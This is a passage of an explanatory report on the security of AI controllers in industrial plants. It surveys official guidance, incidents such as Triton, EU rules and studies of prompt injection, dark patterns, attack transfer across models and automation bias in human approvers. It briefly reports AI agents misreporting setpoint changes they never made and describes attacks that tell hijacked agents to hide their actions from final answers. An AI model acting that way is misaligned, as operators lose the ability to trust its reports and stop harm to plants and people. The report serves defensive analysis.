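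The advice also depends on what counts as low risk. The agencies suggest rating each action by its likelihood, its possible impact and how easily someone could reverse it. The rating should cover everything the agent has the power to do, including through other components that may act on its output.

### Why language models should not make safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They mean physical safety, so the warning covers decisions such as when to shut down a reactor, but not tasks such as summarising maintenance records.

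Their main reason is that a model may give a plausible but false answer. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same alarm could produce different responses, and auditors may not be able to tell why the model gave a particular one. A slow answer may also miss the control process's deadline.

Proving that a model is reliable enough would also be difficult. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. At the third of its four levels, a function must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A system that failed exactly that often would pass n independent tests without an error with probability

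(1 − 0.001)^n

This falls below 5% only after about 3,000 tests, so engineers would need about that many error-free trials to support the claim, and would probably have to repeat them after each model update. The result would apply only to situations like those in the trials, while an attacker would look for different ones. By contrast, simple safety logic with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input combinations, and engineers can test them all.

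It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. A model that ranks alarms does not decide whether to stop the plant, but it may determine which alarm an operator reads first.

### Data out, commands in

CISA and its partners prefer that a plant send data out to an AI system rather than give the system standing access to the plant's network. A data diode can enforce this in hardware by letting data travel in only one direction. If the assistant in the 2025 pump demonstration had worked only from data sent out this way, it would still have read the hidden instruction but would have had no connection through which to start the pump.

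The same arrangement would have prevented the agent at the Korean test plant from doing its job, because the agent could not have changed a setpoint. An attacker could also still affect a plant through people, who may act on bad advice. The exported data is another target, since a central store of plant readings could help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

CISA's zero trust guide warns that separation can also fail when people bridge isolated networks, misconfigure the boundaries between them or carry infected storage devices across. When vendors or remote staff need access, the guide recommends routing them through a jump host, a specially secured computer that serves as the only entrance. The jump host requires a second proof of identity, can record the session, and can close access when the maintenance period ends. The Ukrainian distribution companies attacked in 2015 apparently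 did not require a second proof of identity for remote connections.

A jump host does not check whether a command is sensible. Monitors inside the network typically detect abuse of remote access only once the intruder starts sending malicious commands, which may leave little time to respond.

### Permissions, identities and repeated checks

ASD's ACSC uses a hypothetical agent to show why permissions should be narrow. The agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both, deleting logs that the employee has no authority over. Without write access to the logs, the agent could not have deleted them. For plants, CISA's zero trust guide suggests setting permissions for individual values in a PLC, so that an agent could, for example, change a humidity target and nothing else.

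Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a register, and systems should refuse any agent not on the list. CISA and its partners want logs to show whether an action came from an AI system, a person or an ordinary machine. In the pump demonstration, the connecting software used a normal username and password, so an investigator might not have been able to tell whether the engineer or Claude had started the pump.

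Old equipment limits where these identities can be checked. Most OT networks lack authentication and encryption, and operators often share accounts. A gateway can check which agent sent a command, but an old PLC behind the gateway may accept commands from any device that can reach it.

To deal with stale approvals, ASD's ACSC recommends a central service that rechecks identity and permission for every request. If someone withdraws an agent's permission, its next request fails. The service does not check whether the backup pump is running, so a safety gate is still needed for that.

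Frequent checks are a problem if a plant needs to act while the checking service is offline. CISA's zero trust guide therefore calls for emergency accounts and for network zones that can keep running without outside help. It generally recommends signing messages over encrypting them, partly because operations can then continue if a certificate expires. Attackers can also use emergency accounts to bypass the normal controls, so the guide recommends that these accounts be short-lived and strictly audited.

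### Human approval and the way back

ASD's ACSC says that an agent's designers or operators, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an attacker could persuade the agent that a dangerous action is routine. Approval fatigue weakens this protection, and even an attentive person can approve a bad command if the screen shows false data. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear. Independent meters served the same purpose in the grid experiments.

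The December principles also call for a way to switch every AI-run process back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when to do so. They suggest that operators ask vendors whether their products can run without a constant connection to the vendor's servers, and that contracts let the plant disable AI features.

Switching off the agent does not undo its changes. A conventional controller will keep working towards the last setpoint it received, so the fallback should also restore a known safe setpoint. A threshold may also be crossed too late, since the pressure vessel with badly chosen gains could run normally for weeks until someone restarted it from zero. Manual control requires people who still know how to operate the equipment.

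### Recovery when the other measures fail

CISA's zero trust guide recommends backing up a controller's program, its list of inputs and outputs, and its startup values. Staff should make a full backup immediately before and after every configuration change and regularly test the files on a development system. If they have no such system, they can use engineering software to compare the backup with the running program. They should also keep licensed copies of that software on site. Even so, the control system may take far longer to restore than the service, as it did after the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

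Backups can preserve an attacker's changes. If a corrupted agent alters a controller's gains slightly every day for a month, yesterday's backup contains nearly all of the change. Staff would have to compare the backup with engineering documents or the last settings a person approved. Restoring the software also cannot repair a damaged machine or recover gas that has escaped.

A recovery plan should state who may disconnect which systems, because disconnecting equipment can itself be dangerous. The guide recommends reviewing these plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. It suggests that a plant might stop if it finds an intruder on its safety network, but might keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

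The measures protect different trust relationships, and each has a weakness that another can partly cover.

| Measure | Trust it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out of the plant | Instructions from outside systems | A person may act on bad advice |
| Narrow permissions | Delegated instructions | Other components may act on the agent's output |
| A check at each action | Earlier approvals | The check ignores the state of the plant |
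| Distinct AI identities | Identity | A hijacked agent keeps its valid identity |
| Human approval | Delegated instructions | Fatigue and false data |
| Return to conventional or manual control | The agent's output | Bad setpoints may remain, and manual skills fade |
| Tested recovery | Stored programs and settings | Backups may contain the attacker's changes |

### Triton and the safety controllers

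In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Mandiant, which investigated, reported that they gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they used a program known as Triton or Trisis to try to change the controllers' code. A check between redundant processors failed, and some of the controllers shut the process down safely.

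Mandiant thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing something more harmful. With control of the safety system, they could have stopped the plant at will or kept it from stopping in an emergency, but nobody outside the group knows which they intended.

CISA's zero trust guide mentions the malware only in a list of examples, but much of its advice applies to the attack. Separating control systems from safety systems would have made the workstation harder to reach, and a well-run jump host would have added another obstacle. The guide also recommends requiring a second proof of identity before anyone changes the logic of a critical system, and notes that plants often use physical access for this.

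The Saudi plant's controllers already had such a device, a physical key switch that could block programming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed programming. The advice would probably have stopped this attack if the plant had followed it every day. An alarm that sounded whenever the key was in the programming position would have exposed the lapse.

### What independence requires

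A safety controller in its own box is independent only if an attacker cannot reach it through something it shares with the main controller. Suppose a safety system fails by itself in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. Let c be the chance that an attacker who has corrupted the main controller can also disable the safety system. The chance that the safety system fails during an attack is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.001

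The result is 0.1% if c is zero and about 5.1% if c is 5%. Making the safety hardware ten times more reliable would reduce the 5.1% only to about 5.0%, so removing the shared route matters far more than buying a better controller.

At the Saudi plant, the attack went through the programming workstation. A shared password, remote connection, pressure sensor or sticking valve could have a similar effect. Full separation costs more because the plant has to buy and maintain duplicates of many components.

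AI agents can link the control and safety systems in ways that a network diagram does not show. If one coding agent drafts the programs for both the main and the safety controllers, a planted instruction could corrupt both. A maintenance agent that can approve bypasses during testing could switch off protection without changing any code. Engineers can look for such links by checking whether any AI component could change the safety system, directly or indirectly. The safety system can still send its readings out through a data diode, which lets an agent monitor the system but not alter it.

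### Binding rules in the European Union

The AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design these systems to log events, allow human oversight and resist manipulation.

Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already in service when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so plants that keep equipment for decades could run exempt systems for a long time.

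One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

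The category may leave out some AI controllers because classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do. For example, an agent that adjusts pumps to save electricity might not count as a safety component, even though an attacker could use it to raise the pressure in a pipe.

The European Union has a separate law for machines, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An outside body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. The regulation covers robots and many other machines, but not a whole power grid or water network.

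The July amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's annex. According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, this exempts machinery from direct application of the Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, likewise says the change excludes the Act's technical obligations. The Act's rules for AI in other regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, and summaries written before the final text may wrongly give that date for machinery.

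A factory that adds an AI agent to an existing machine may count as the machine's manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation if the change is a substantial modification that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The factory would then have to show that the modified machine is safe.

### The Department of Energy's testbeds

The US government has also built testbeds for AI in the energy sector. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one, Mjölnir, in April. Utilities and suppliers can upload a model used for grid operations or planning and attack it in several ways. The tests measure how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise.

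Stormbreaker extends this work to language models and AI agents in OT. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) describes two testing methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

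Configuration transfer could reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as the effect of adding an orchestrator in the OMNI-LEAK experiments. Limit discovery gives a less certain result, because an attacker may find a kind of difficulty other than the one the testers increased.

Neither announcement includes test results, and the department does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, so the testbeds do not yet show which agents are safe enough for a plant. Xia also lists the department's testbed for AI agents among earlier work that does not corrupt the evidence that both an agent and its safety gate rely on. A utility worried about false readings would need to add that test itself, by falsifying the data that both receive and checking whether either one detects the change.

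## What changes when the target is a machine instead of an operator

Handing an operator's decisions to an AI controller removes some weaknesses and adds others. Fixed automation, such as a PLC's program, has its own weaknesses. Parts of the comparison below are inferred, because researchers have rarely tried the same attack on both people and machines.

| | Human operator | Fixed automation | AI controller |
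|---|---|---|---|
| What can mislead it | False readings, forged orders, threats and bribes | False readings, valid commands from an intruder | False readings, forged messages, instructions hidden in documents |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Often milliseconds | Often seconds |
| Repeatability of an attack | Low, because people differ and remember earlier tricks | High, because the same input in the same state has the same effect | Mixed, because an attack may work in only some runs, but a new session may have no memory of earlier attempts |
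| Sites affected at once | Usually few | Every site with the same flawed device | Every site with the same model, and sometimes those with other models |
| Knowledge from outside the data | Senses, experience, colleagues | None | General knowledge from training, but current facts only through its inputs and tools |
| Trace left afterwards | Command logs and a witness | Command logs and a program that engineers can rerun | Command logs, the text it read, and stated reasons that may be false |

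### People and agents facing the same tricks

The closest direct comparisons of people and AI agents come from shopping and booking websites. These sites use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a paid extra that the site has already ticked. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested people and six AI agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. The designs worked on people about a third of the time and on the agents 55% to 79% of the time. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated pages, neither people nor agents made the unwanted choice.

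The difference between people and agents depended on the trick. False signs of popularity worked on people in 18% of cases and on agents in 60% to 94%. Hidden extras worked on people in 55% of cases, within the agents' range of 50% to 86%.

*SusBench* (2025) found almost no gap between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of dark patterns, and its five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%. People did about equally well in SusBench and DECEPTICON, so the two results differ in how well the agents did. AI agents helped to produce both sets of tasks in DECEPTICON, which may have favoured designs that work on agents.

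People and agents also fail for different reasons. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people and six agents on 16 dark patterns. People skimmed the page or agreed out of habit, while agents prioritized finishing the task. In one test, a shop slipped an extra item into the basket. Seven in ten people avoided buying it, but an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and paid anyway. An AI controller could similarly notice an odd reading and carry on with its work order.

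Evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites simulations in which 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing, and reports that AI email agents failed more than 97% of the time in the worst configurations. The human figures come from separate studies, and the researchers had searched for configurations that made the agents fail. The results show how much an agent's instructions matter, but not how agents usually compare with people.

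No published experiment appears to have given the same false plant readings or forged work orders to human operators and AI controllers. Separate studies cannot fill that gap because their scenarios and screens differ too much, a limitation that *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) notes for its own results. The website experiments suggest that the agents of 2025 were about as easy to deceive as people, if not easier, but they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026 or about trained operators.

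### What a person can check outside the data

In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave their instruments false signals. In one test, a false radio beam guided the aircraft towards a point about 2 km too far along the runway. Four pilots could see the runway well enough to land anyway. The other 26 abandoned the landing, on average with just over a minute left before touchdown. An attacker who wanted only to cause delays would have succeeded in those 26 cases. The view outside helped the pilots recognise the problem, though several said bad weather would have made this harder.

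In another test, a false alarm warned that the ground was dangerously close. Twenty pilots obeyed it and climbed away. On the next approach, only one of those 20 climbed away again, and 11 switched the warning system off. The pilots learned from being fooled once, which an AI controller without a memory of earlier sessions could not do, but many of them lost a real protection by disabling the system. Similarly, frequent false alerts about nearby aircraft led 26 of the 30 pilots to turn the collision-avoidance system down or off.

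The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, so a crew on an ordinary flight might take longer to become suspicious.

Operators who work at a distance lose much of this advantage. *On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot* (2019) describes an experiment in which 40 people steered a robot from a remote control panel. Fourteen drove it past a danger sign, after which the panel showed simulated sensor values. Ten of those 14 rated the readings' accuracy at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had only the panel to go by, much as an AI controller has only its inputs.

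The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* explains why image-recognition models can fail where people do not. Such a model learns patterns from its training pictures but has no concept of a stop sign, so a few pieces of tape on the sign can change its answer, though a person would still recognize it. Language models have much broader knowledge. One may be able to explain that a failing bearing often squeals, but it cannot hear the bearing without a connected microphone.

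A person on site can smell a leak, call the colleague who supposedly sent an order, or refuse to act until someone explains it. Engineers in Ukraine restored power by going to the substations in person. Designers can give an AI controller some of the same options, as Xia did by letting agents read independent meters and pass doubtful requests to a person. But designers have to anticipate which outside evidence will matter, while an operator can improvise.

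### Why machines can be easier to secure

A company can test a machine far more thoroughly than it can test its staff. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plant could not try thousands of deceptions on its control-room crew, because the crew would soon expect them.

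These rates are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses before an attacker does, but they are not forecasts for a plant. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while an outsider normally would have neither advantage.

Engineers can also limit exactly what a machine is able to do, for example by letting it change only a single humidity target. A technician with keys to the plant can open any valve in it, so the company has to rely on training, supervision and good character.

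Models are also faster to correct than operators. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, every site can install the same update, while retraining the staff of 100 plants might take months. A faulty update would spread just as quickly, so a cautious company would install each update at a few sites first.

Attackers can bribe a human operator, threaten the operator's family or exploit fatigue on a night shift. These methods don't work on an AI controller, but attackers can still write text that promises it rewards or threatens it with penalties. In the competition, such attempts succeeded 4.0% of the time, slightly above the overall rate of about 3.2%.

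### When one attack works on several models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found that attacks that worked on a more resistant model transferred better. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

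An attacker could develop an attack against the strongest model available and expect it to work on many weaker ones. Switching to another supplier's model protects a plant most if the new model is also more resistant to attack.

Such broad attacks are a minority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, found that most attacks were specific to one model and one task, but that a significant number worked across several with small changes. In the later competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which may have made the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

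Models may share weaknesses because of how developers train them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured its effect by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. For a group of M models, their score is

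score = k / M

where k is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the group. A score of 1/M means that one attack is enough. A score of 1 can mean that every model needs its own attack, or that the attacks never reach the chosen share.

Finding the true minimum is too hard when the models are large, so the researchers estimated it. They searched for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group.

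| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Training on a shared teacher made both groups easier to break with a few attacks. In a third group, of ten small models, the score fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. Testing each model alone would have missed much of that change.

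The researchers had full access to the models and were trying to obtain harmful text, so the figures do not measure how many attacks would hijack a group of plant agents. The results suggest that two products with different brand names may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same third model, and a buyer may have no way to find out whether they did.

Models' ordinary mistakes also overlap, as in the card-game experiment, and using different models only partly reduces the overlap. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasters with the error correlation typical of different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Surprising events would make any set of good forecasters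 err together, so part of that correlation is weak evidence that the models are alike.

### One hundred sites with the same weakness

Suppose an attacker tries to deceive the controllers at 100 pumping stations, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about five stations fail. The chance that 20 or more fail is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), for k from 20 to 100

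which is about one in ten million. Now suppose that all 100 use the same AI model, and that an attack has a 5% chance of working everywhere and otherwise works nowhere. The average is still five, but all 100 stations fail together one time in twenty.

The next table adds two cases in which half the stations use a second model. In the last row, an attack that works on one model has a 50% chance of working on the other, which is near the lower end of the range for attacks that worked on Opus 4.5.

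| Arrangement | Average failures | No station fails | 20 or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5 | 0.6% | About 1 in 10 million | Practically never |
| One model | 5 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Two models with unrelated weaknesses | 5 | 90.25% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two models, half of attacks transfer | 5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

An attacker who needs only one station to fail does best when failures are independent, because at least one station then fails 99.4% of the time. The shared model is worse for a region whose spare capacity and repair crews can cover the loss of five stations but not 100. Adding a second model makes total failure much rarer but increases the chance that an attack disables at least 50 stations.

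A shared weakness can also stay hidden for a long time. If ten different attacks each have a 5% chance of working at every station, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten failed attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the stations are safe.

Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, because a model's answers vary. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although those on the Claude and GPT models still worked at least half the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared model is vulnerable to an attack, and that if it is, the attack has a 50% chance of working at each station. The average is again five failed stations, but one time in ten about 50 fail. Three independent attempts at each station would raise that 50 to about 88.

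The attacker also has to get the text to every site, perhaps through a supplier's bulletin that all 100 agents read. Differences in equipment between sites and local safety gates would stop some of the commands. A hijacked agent might adapt to the equipment at each site, as the intruders in Ukraine did in 2015, but nobody has shown this across many real plants.

Fixed automation can also fail at many sites at once if they use a PLC with the same flaw. Operators vary more in how they respond. At the rates seen in phishing simulations, a fraudulent email to 100 operators might deceive 9 to 20 of them, and a single operator who reports it could warn the rest. AI controllers could provide a similar warning if each site reported suspicious messages to a central team.

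### The trace after an attack

Investigators can ask a deceived operator what the screen showed and why an order seemed genuine, although memories are unreliable. An AI controller could leave a fuller record if its owner stores every document, reading and message that reaches it. Investigators could then replay that record hundreds of times with one document removed and see whether the controller still issues the dangerous command.

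*The Authority Gap*, an opinion article in Security Management by an aerospace security manager, points out that ordinary logs may record that an agent changed a part's tolerance but not why. It recommends storing the agent's reasoning as well. That could help, but stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, since agents at the Korean test plant reported setpoint changes they had never made.

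An attacker may also tell the agent to hide what it did. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The action would still appear in the tool log, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### When the AI selects what the approver sees

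The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that people can easily spot many attacks on AI, such as image changes that make a model mistake a turtle for a rifle. Keeping a person involved may therefore help defend against these attacks, but Danks also warned that AI increasingly filters the information people use to make decisions. If an attack corrupts the filter, the person may never see the information that would reveal it.

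Suppose an operator had to approve stopping pump A in the example of the forged delivery note. The AI controller's request shows the note, pump A's vibration readings and a free slot in the schedule, but omits pump B's failure. An attentive operator could reasonably approve the request, and the attacker would not have needed to study or deceive that operator separately.

If the attack deceives the AI controller with probability p, and the approver then refuses with probability q, the chance that the command goes through is

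p × (1 − q)

If p is 5%, an approver who catches 80% of bad requests reduces it to 1%.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that an agent is deceiving them. In the study, 303 people did office, medical and programming tasks with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. With only a warning at the start, participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases, and 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack. If approvers at a plant refused 8.6% of bad requests, the chance in the example would fall only from 5% to 4.6%.

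A reminder beside every answer raised detection to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a plant using one would need a way to recognise suspicious output. Participants with technical expertise had a slightly lower detection rate than the others (6.8% compared with 9.6%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The participants were paid volunteers with no patients or machinery at risk, so operators might be more careful.

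Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, makes the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a small study in which pilots chose an airport for an emergency diversion. One of eight pilots working without AI chose a poor airport without considering the traffic there, compared with three to six of eight in the groups with AI support.

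Automation bias varies widely. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, only 25 of 150 people accepted a wrong AI assessment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all involved experts on tasks that suited their work, which gives some reason to expect less automation bias from plant operators than from online volunteers.

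Making an AI controller more accurate can weaken human oversight. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught fewer failures when a system was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer than when they did the task by hand. Operators who have seen an AI controller make the right decisions for months may therefore be less likely to notice when someone hijacks it.

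Explanations and training have not reliably stopped people from following wrong advice from automated aids. Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* followed 75% of an aid's correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones, and making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed the wrong ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that training and reminders to verify have had little success. Some users made errors even after opening information that would have exposed those errors.

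The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An approver who can see pump B's status on the same screen is more likely to check it than one who has to log in to another system.

Human review can still help. In a study by Tang and colleagues, people supervising an agent avoided more dark patterns than people working alone in ten of the 16 tests and fewer in two. Both groups avoided all of them in the other four. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, but they reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people working alone, and several admitted looking only at the item the agent had chosen. Stopping the task did no harm in that experiment, whereas interrupting a chemical process can be dangerous.

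The approver is best protected when the evidence reaches them by a route the AI cannot tamper with. For the pump request, a fixed program could display the status of both pumps directly from the PLC, and the operator could call someone standing beside pump B.

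## Which industries are most exposed

Among eight common industrial settings, water utilities and electricity networks with many small generators are probably the most exposed today, because outsiders can reach much of their equipment over the internet or a mobile network. Most of that equipment still follows fixed programs, so the ranking would change if AI controllers took over more decisions. Ports would move up, for example, because freight companies already act on documents and messages from many other firms.

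### Five questions about exposure

Five questions help to compare settings as different as a port and a chemical plant.

1. How much can the automation do without a person's approval?
2. How easily can an outsider influence what it reads or receives?
3. How quickly would harm develop?
4. Could the operator undo the harm?
5. Would an independent safeguard stop it?

Adding up a score for each answer would be misleading, because one good answer can make up for several bad ones. Suppose 20% of attacks on a chemical plant produce a dangerous command, but the plant's safety system fails only once in 1,000 emergencies. Then 0.02% of attacks cause an accident. If only 2% of attacks on a water utility produce a dangerous command, but the utility has no other safeguard, an attack there is 100 times as likely to cause an accident, although the chemical accident might still be far worse.

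| Setting | What automation can do | Outsiders' access to its inputs | Time before harm | Can the operator undo it? | Independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Run pumps and valves, set chemical doses | Easy at many sites | Minutes to hours | Service yes, illness no | Varies; some alarms run in the same PLC |
| Electricity with many small generators | Change output, disconnect generators | Easy at many sites | Seconds | Usually within hours | Protective relays, automatic cuts in demand |
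| Heating and buildings | Set temperatures and airflow | Moderate | Hours | Usually | Boiler cut-outs, manual valves |
| Ports and freight | Release containers, schedule cranes and lorries | Easy, because outside firms supply the data | Hours to days | Delays yes, stolen cargo rarely | Checks at the gate |
| Factories and warehouses | Run machines, robots and conveyors | Moderate | Under a second to hours | Lost output yes, injuries no | Guards and emergency stops |
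| Chemical plants | Set flows, temperatures and pressures | Hard at well-run sites | Seconds to hours | Shutdowns yes, explosions no | Safety instrumented system |
| Rail | Set routes and signals, drive some trains | Hard, apart from some radio links | Seconds | Delays yes, collisions no | Separate logic that blocks conflicting routes |
| Data centres | Control cooling and backup power | Hard | Minutes | Usually | Servers that switch off when too hot |

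The table below ranks the settings twice, from most exposed (1) to least exposed (8). The present ranking covers attacks on the systems that control the equipment now. The other ranking assumes that AI controllers that can read documents and messages are given authority to change setpoints or dispatch equipment, and that the safeguards stay the same.

| Setting | Present rank | Rank with wider use of AI | Confidence in present rank |
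|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 2 | Fairly high |
| Electricity with many small generators | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
| Heating and buildings | 3 | 6 | Low |
| Ports and freight | 4 | 3 | Moderate |
| Factories and warehouses | 5 | 5 | Low |
| Chemical plants | 6 | 4 | Moderate |
| Rail | 7 | 8 | Moderate |
| Data centres | 8 | 7 | Low |

These rankings are judgements, because there appears to be no public count of attacks per site that would allow a fair comparison between industries. Industries ranked next to each other could easily swap places. An industry's fall in rank means only that others would become more exposed, not that AI would make that industry safer.

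### Where AI already controls equipment

The better evidence that AI controls a plant is a named site where it changes settings in normal operation without a person approving each change. Companies often announce plans for AI to run a plant, but these announcements don't show that it is already doing so.

| Operator and site | What the AI controls | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google, several data centres | Cooling | Described in 2018 |
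| K-water, Hwaseong, South Korea | Chemical doses for drinking water | Pilot completed April 2022 |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi, Japan | Distillation at a chemical plant | Adopted March 2023 |
| Daejeon city, South Korea | Doses of coagulant, which makes dirt clump together | Full operation from May 2025 |
| Aramco, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Announced October 2025 |

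The two industrial examples outside water treatment and data centres use software from the Japanese company Yokogawa. The software uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software after it had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. A later case study, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the system as still in use.

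At Fadhili, several AI agents jointly control the gas-treatment unit directly, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). Turbomachinery International (2025) reports that the unit initially used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Operators also intervened by hand much less often. The installation was still being evaluated in detail at the time, so it is weaker evidence of routine use than the Japanese column.

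K-water, South Korea's state water company, has given AI a broader role. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the Hwaseong plant as operating autonomously, and Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* adds that the plant adjusts to sudden changes, such as cloudy water after heavy rain, without relying on manual intervention. Notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the AI's chemical dosing as minimal, which suggests that staff do not approve each dose. According to slides published by the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), the AI also sets ozone doses and the schedule for running filters.

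K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by 2024, but that plan doesn't show how many plants use it now. The Daejeon system is narrower. It doses coagulant automatically while monitoring water conditions such as cloudiness, acidity and temperature (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, 2025).

Other announcements describe future plans, so they aren't evidence that AI is in control today. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports the company's statement that its AI will choose and carry out operating methods without an operator. Busan Metropolitan City aims to complete the infrastructure for autonomous water treatment in 2029.

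Google's account of its data centre cooling system describes the clearest limits on an AI controller. Every five minutes, the AI reads data from thousands of sensors and chooses new settings. The data centre's own control system checks these settings against fixed safety limits before applying them, and staff can return to conventional control at any time.

In all five cases the AI appears to work from measurements rather than documents, so an attacker could reach it with false sensor readings but not with a hidden instruction in an email. The document-reading agents that attackers can hijack with text are still mostly in laboratories and test plants, at least officially, so the current ranking depends mainly on attacks against fixed automation.

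### Water

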